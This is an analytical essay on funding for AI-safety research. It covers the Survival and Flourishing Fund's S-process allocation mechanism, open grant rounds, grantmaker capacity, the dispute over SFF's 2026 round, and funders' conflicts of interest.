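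Suppose Ana and Ben are evaluating a theory group and a testing group, and the funder has $200,000 to give. They score each successive $50,000 as follows:

| Part of the grant | Ana, theory | Ana, testing | Ben, theory | Ben, testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $50,000 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Second $50,000 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Third $50,000 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Fourth $50,000 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

If the funder trusts them equally, each gets two turns:

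1. Ana's first $50,000 goes to theory, which she scores at 7 against 6 for testing.
2. Ben's first $50,000 goes to testing.
3. Ana compares theory's second $50,000, which she scores at 6, with testing's second, which she scores at 5. She gives to theory again.
4. Ben gives to testing again.

Each group gets $100,000, although Ben thinks the theory group is worthless. If the funder had averaged the evaluators' scores instead, testing would have received $150,000 and theory $50,000. If both evaluators had needed to approve each grant, theory would have received nothing. The S-process therefore favours projects that one evaluator loves, even if others see no point in them. The funder can limit this by giving one evaluator more turns. If Ben had three of the four turns, theory would get only $50,000.

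Ana can't gain influence by doubling all her scores, because the software compares them only with her other scores. But an applicant can gain by persuading Ana that she could use a lot of money. Suppose Ana values the first dollar at v, thinks the project could use at most L dollars, and draws a straight line between the two. After the project has received x dollars, she values the next one at:

v × (1 − x/L)

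If L is $100,000, the next dollar after the first $50,000 is worth half as much to her as the first dollar. If L is $400,000, it is worth 87.5% as much, so the software will keep giving the project money for longer. An honest applicant with a small plan may lose out to one with a vague plan to expand.

Real rounds have more evaluators. The 2025 round had twelve, split between a main track and two smaller ones for projects promoting fairness or freedom, plus a simulated evaluator that averaged everyone's estimates. Of the 88 grants SFF recommended, 30 got all their money from a single track. For example, all $200,000 recommended for AI Safety Camp came from the Freedom Track, and all $289,000 recommended for MATS came from the Main Track. The other evaluators may still have liked these projects, since money from one evaluator reduces the need for money from the next.

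SFF also let applicants take some of their money as a matching pledge, which pays out only if other donors contribute. Applicants who did so got a boost in the algorithm, and pledges made up about 28% of the total recommended funding. Matching pledges suit an organisation with existing supporters better than a newcomer without any.

### An unknown applicant's chances

Suppose our physicist has finished her doctorate and wants $60,000 to test her own idea. She can't apply to the OpenAI Foundation for AI safety work, and the Astralis Foundation doesn't take unsolicited requests. She could email Macroscopic, but it doesn't respond to most proposals. Longview and Schmidt Sciences had no open calls in AI safety on 1 November 2026. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which expects to give about $40 million in 2026, has no open application either. Manifund suggests posting a proposal on its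 own site instead.

Coefficient Giving has some open calls, but they are mainly for training, events and new organisations. BlueDot's grants are her most obvious option, because BlueDot supports newcomers and decides quickly. She could also try a small open round like the one grantmaking.ai ran last summer.

The $1M grantmaking.ai round was very open to applicants its funders didn't know. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced grants of $5,000 to $50,000 for work on reducing existential risk from AI. According to Manifund's *grantmaking ai*, individuals could apply without a legal entity and could ask for money to change careers. One reviewer, the researcher Gavin Leech, said he wanted "weird maybe-cool ideas", among other things. Most of each application was public, so other donors could read it.

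The round received 581 applications and funded 33 of them, or 5.7%, with an average grant of about $30,000. The organisers screened out 143, and the reviewers endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got no money from the round. Funding them at the average amount would have cost about $1.8 million, or 0.5% of what Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026 alone. An endorsement may have been a fairly low bar, and some of the 58 may have found money elsewhere. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the field simply has more money than people to use it. Experienced founders may be scarce while beginners with reasonable small projects still go unfunded.

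By comparison, SFF's evaluators looked at about 200 proposals in its 2026 main round and SFF recommended 115 grants, so more than half of the applicants who got that far were successful. For an applicant with no connections, the harder step is probably earlier, when she has to interest one of the Speculators.

A researcher who applies to several funders may keep meeting the same judges. Abramovitch reviewed applications for grantmaking.ai as well as running the Falcon Fund. Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz were SFF evaluators in 2025 and are now on the list for Lightcone Commons, a newer S-process. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and advises Schmidt Sciences' safety programme. Applying to several funders therefore gives a researcher fewer independent chances than the number of funders suggests.

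### More money than time to give it away

A donor can double a funder's budget with one decision, but the funder can't double its staff as quickly. Good grantmakers have to know the research and the people doing it, and most people with that knowledge could be doing research themselves. The table uses Manifund's rough estimates of staff working on AI safety.

| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | Staff | Giving per staff member |
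|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 3 | $83 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40 million | 1 | $40 million |
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 75 | $13 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | 18 | $11 million |
| SFF | $64 million | 10, plus 12 part-time evaluators | $6 million |
| Manifund | $8 million | 2 | $4 million |

The figure of 75 people at Coefficient Giving includes a share of its support staff. Only 43 people work on its AI-focused grantmaking teams, so each would have to grant about $23 million a year, or roughly $450,000 a week.

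Small grants tend to take more staff time per dollar than large ones, which matters when a funder has plenty of money but too few staff. Suppose one project needs $5 million, would do 50 units of good and takes 20 hours to investigate. Another needs $50,000, would do two units of good and takes ten hours. The small project does four times as much good per dollar, but the large one does more than twelve times as much per hour of the grantmaker's time, so such a funder should choose the large one. This policy is sensible for each such funder, but it leaves newcomers dependent on the few funders with small budgets. More than half of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made for catastrophic risks date from 2026.

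Faster decisions can save funders time and help applicants. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations and needs fewer approvals, which let it approve the first grant for Tsimerman's institute in 12 days. Someone with a job offer that expires next week can't wait for a funding round that takes five months, as SFF's does.

The main risk is that nobody notices a serious flaw. If each person who checks a grant has a one in five chance of missing the flaw, and their mistakes are independent, three people will all miss it 0.8% of the time and two people 4% of the time. In practice the extra approver usually depends on the first person's investigation, so removing an approver probably raises the risk by less than this. But a mistake on a $160 million grant matters far more than one on a $30,000 grant.

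Fast funding decisions may also favour famous applicants. A funder can more easily decide in 12 days about a Fields medallist than about a stranger, whose claims it has to check. One solution is to give strangers a small amount quickly and see what they do with it, as BlueDot does with its rapid grants.

Giving many people the power to approve grants creates a different problem, known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a project would do harm, for example by making AI more capable, and each of 40 regrantors has a 2% chance of wrongly thinking it good. If all 40 see it and judge independently, there is a 55% chance that at least one will fund it. But an unusual project that really is good has the same 55% chance of being funded if each regrantor has only a 2% chance of seeing its merits. A donor who wants such projects funded has to accept more bad grants or find regrantors with better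 judgement.

### Do researchers study what funders like?

Funders try to influence what people work on. Through Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving lists organisations it would like someone to start. Tallinn's priorities at SFF include off-switches for AI, liability laws and certification for data centres. It is harder to tell whether applicants change their research to fit these priorities or only change how they describe it, and most of the evidence is anecdotal.

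Aaron Scher, a former student organiser interested in alignment, described how people might switch topics too often. In his example, the enthusiasm of Holden Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy, draws people into evaluating AI models, and they leave for governance once that becomes the bigger subject. But Scher found that having a grant himself made him less likely to change what he was doing, which was sometimes good and sometimes kept him from moving to something better. He thought grantmakers could help if they had more time to talk to the people they fund.

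A researcher may choose a fashionable topic when she applies for a grant, then keep working on it after it stops looking promising because that is what the funder paid for. Longer grants would give her more security but might keep her on the wrong project for longer. Funders could reduce this problem by telling grantees plainly that they are free to change direction.

The health researchers Myers studied needed very large sums to change topic, which suggests that established scientists won't follow every funding trend. Beginners are probably easier to influence. They have no students or reputation tied to an older subject, and they often need the next grant to pay their rent.

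In 2025, applicants to SFF could flag their projects for the Fairness Track, the Freedom Track or both. Projects flagged for fairness received $14.3 million in recommendations, but the Fairness Track's evaluators recommended only $1.8 million in total, so most of the recommendations for these projects must have come from people with other priorities. Flagging a project is much easier than changing a research agenda, so a funder that counts grants by applicants' own labels will learn little about what those applicants study.

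The unpredictability of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) may protect applicants from the pressure to conform. For 2026, SFF advertised budgets of $10 million to $20 million for the Main Track and $2 million to $4 million for a specialised track. It ended up recommending $13.5 million in the Main Track and $31.2 million, about half of the round, in the specialised Freedom Track. An applicant who tailored her proposal to the Main Track because she expected it to have the most money would have guessed wrong.

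An obvious reply to the complaint that researchers conform to funders' views is that donors should pay for what they think is useful. A donor who believes a line of theory is hopeless would waste money by funding it just to be fair. Donors may also know better than a beginner which questions others have already answered. If a beginner changes topic because a funder explained why the first one wouldn't work, the funder's influence has done some good.

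Deferring to a funder because one doesn't know better is more dangerous when that funder supplies half the money and nobody can easily check the research. If Coefficient Giving wrongly dismisses a promising approach, few other donors could pay for a whole group to pursue it. Researchers who disagree may also keep quiet, which makes the funder less likely to discover its mistake. Open Philanthropy's worldviews contest addressed this cheaply by rewarding people who argued against the funder's opinions, but $225,000 in essay prizes can't sustain a dissenting research group for long.

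### The dispute over SFF's 2026 round

The S-process is meant to let unusual projects through, but in 2026 some of its evaluators objected to how SFF ran it. One of them wrote *SFF is very suboptimal* while the round was still under way, calling the experience "bad for both applicants and recommenders". SFF had told evaluators the work would take only 30 hours, but the required tasks took much longer. One task was to look at 150 to 200 applications in an hour, or 18 to 24 seconds each. The applications were so long that the evaluator wrote, "I think I read zero applications in full." The software also sometimes deleted notes.

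The evaluator still thought SFF did much more good than harm, and that its grants probably did more than half as much good as a better system could have done with the same money. Another evaluator from the round endorsed the whole criticism. Someone used to NIH applications, which can run to more than 100 pages, found SFF's form easier.

SFC replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 proposals and could divide up the rest. It found that its software had restored an old version of the evaluator's notes in one case and cut them short in three others, and it offered to recover them. SFC admitted that its software didn't consistently meet a high standard. But it defended the long form, saying that a shorter one "would lead to more low-effort submissions on the margin". It also said that Speculators had approved more than $8 million in April and May, so some applicants didn't have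 to wait for the main round.

A long application form discourages careless applicants, but it also takes up serious applicants' time, and evaluators who read only summaries get little benefit from the extra pages.

A more serious dispute was over who could stop a grant. One evaluator complained of "confusing policies on applicant eligibility", some of which were meant to limit funding for advocacy. The other evaluator said SFF had asked them not to write about their main concern until it settled its policy in September.

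On 9 September SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". SFC had also declined to carry out some grants that evaluators recommended. It doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to support work likely to make public debate about AI angrier and cruder.

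Part of the confusion came from a new panel of nine outside organisations. SFC asked them to review 30 to 35 proposed grants and give a positive or negative opinion, or abstain. Early messages to evaluators had described the panel as able to approve or veto grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) calls this "a miscommunication due to internal confusion within SFC", for which Ashkie takes responsibility. According to the document, the panel only advises and SFC decides.

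SFC says it consults the panel because it "takes responsibility for the effects of grants that it helps facilitate". An evaluator who loves a project may overlook the harm it could do to others in the field, and organisations working in the same area are well placed to notice. SFC expects to use the panel more if AI causes more chaos.

But this also weakens what makes the S-process unusual. In the earlier example, Ana could fund the theory group without Ben's agreement. If SFC rejects her choice after hearing from a panel that agrees with Ben, the group again needs something closer to consensus. The panel's members may also compete with the projects they judge. Four members have agreed to let SFC name them, and SFF recommended money for at least three of them in 2025: FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety and the Foundation for American Innovation. SFC tells evaluators how many opinions were positive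 and negative, but only its staff and funders see how each organisation answered. That helps members speak freely, though a rejected applicant can't tell whether a rival objected.

In October, SFF withdrew a funding recommendation for the alignment researcher John Wentworth, raising the question of whether a funder should judge what grantees say as well as what they study. SFF had recommended $258,000 for his research in 2025. A year later, it announced a new recommendation, then said it had learned of public statements by him that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF".

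A private donor can refuse to support someone whose statements it finds repugnant, and grantees can damage the reputation of a fund that pays them. But such refusals may make other researchers more cautious about what they say, including about AI policy or the funder itself, especially if they don't know what the funder will tolerate. SFF could reduce that caution by publishing its rules on public statements before the next round opens, so that applicants can decide whether to accept them.

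Some of SFF's donors are also funding an alternative. Tallinn and Moskovitz both contributed to Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, announced in July. It uses a process similar to SFF's with a shorter application, and aims to hold a round every month. It expected to grant about $45 million in its first round but had published no results by 1 November. If it works, applicants will get faster decisions, but most of the money will still come from the same donors.

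### Funders' own interests

A funder with shares in an AI company has a reason to avoid research or policy work that could lower the shares' value. Coefficient Giving tries to avoid this conflict by donating such shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default. According to Manifund, the charity says Coefficient Giving expects its investments in AI and biosecurity companies to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

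This is a good precaution, but it doesn't make Coefficient Giving completely indifferent to the companies' success, because it also gives to the malaria charity in other ways. If the shares do well, the charity will need less from Coefficient Giving, which can spend the difference on something else. That is a much weaker incentive than owning the shares. A stricter policy would be to give the shares to a charity Coefficient Giving would never otherwise support, though then it would be giving money to a cause it thinks less important.

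Astralis goes further by refusing money from governments and political parties active in AI policy, as well as from major AI companies and their staff. It is considering funding work on how to oversee AI companies, and can do so without worrying that one of them will stop donating. But it gives up a lot of potential funding, since Anthropic's staff are among the people most likely to give large sums to AI safety. The rule also can't exclude every financial interest, because a donor who works elsewhere may still own shares in AI companies.

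The OpenAI Foundation has the most obvious conflict of interest. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the team that funds research on the safety of AI models. A researcher who wants to show that OpenAI's models are unsafe might reasonably look for money elsewhere, even if the foundation would treat her fairly.

Evaluators can have conflicts of interest too, since the people who know a small field best usually work in it. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who run MIRI, were two of the six evaluators on SFF's Main Track in 2025. In an earlier round, SFF let evaluators with a conflict answer questions about an organisation but not recommend money for it. SFF recommended $1.6 million for MIRI in 2025, with only $46,000 from the Main Track and the rest from the Freedom Track, where Bourgon and Soares had no vote.
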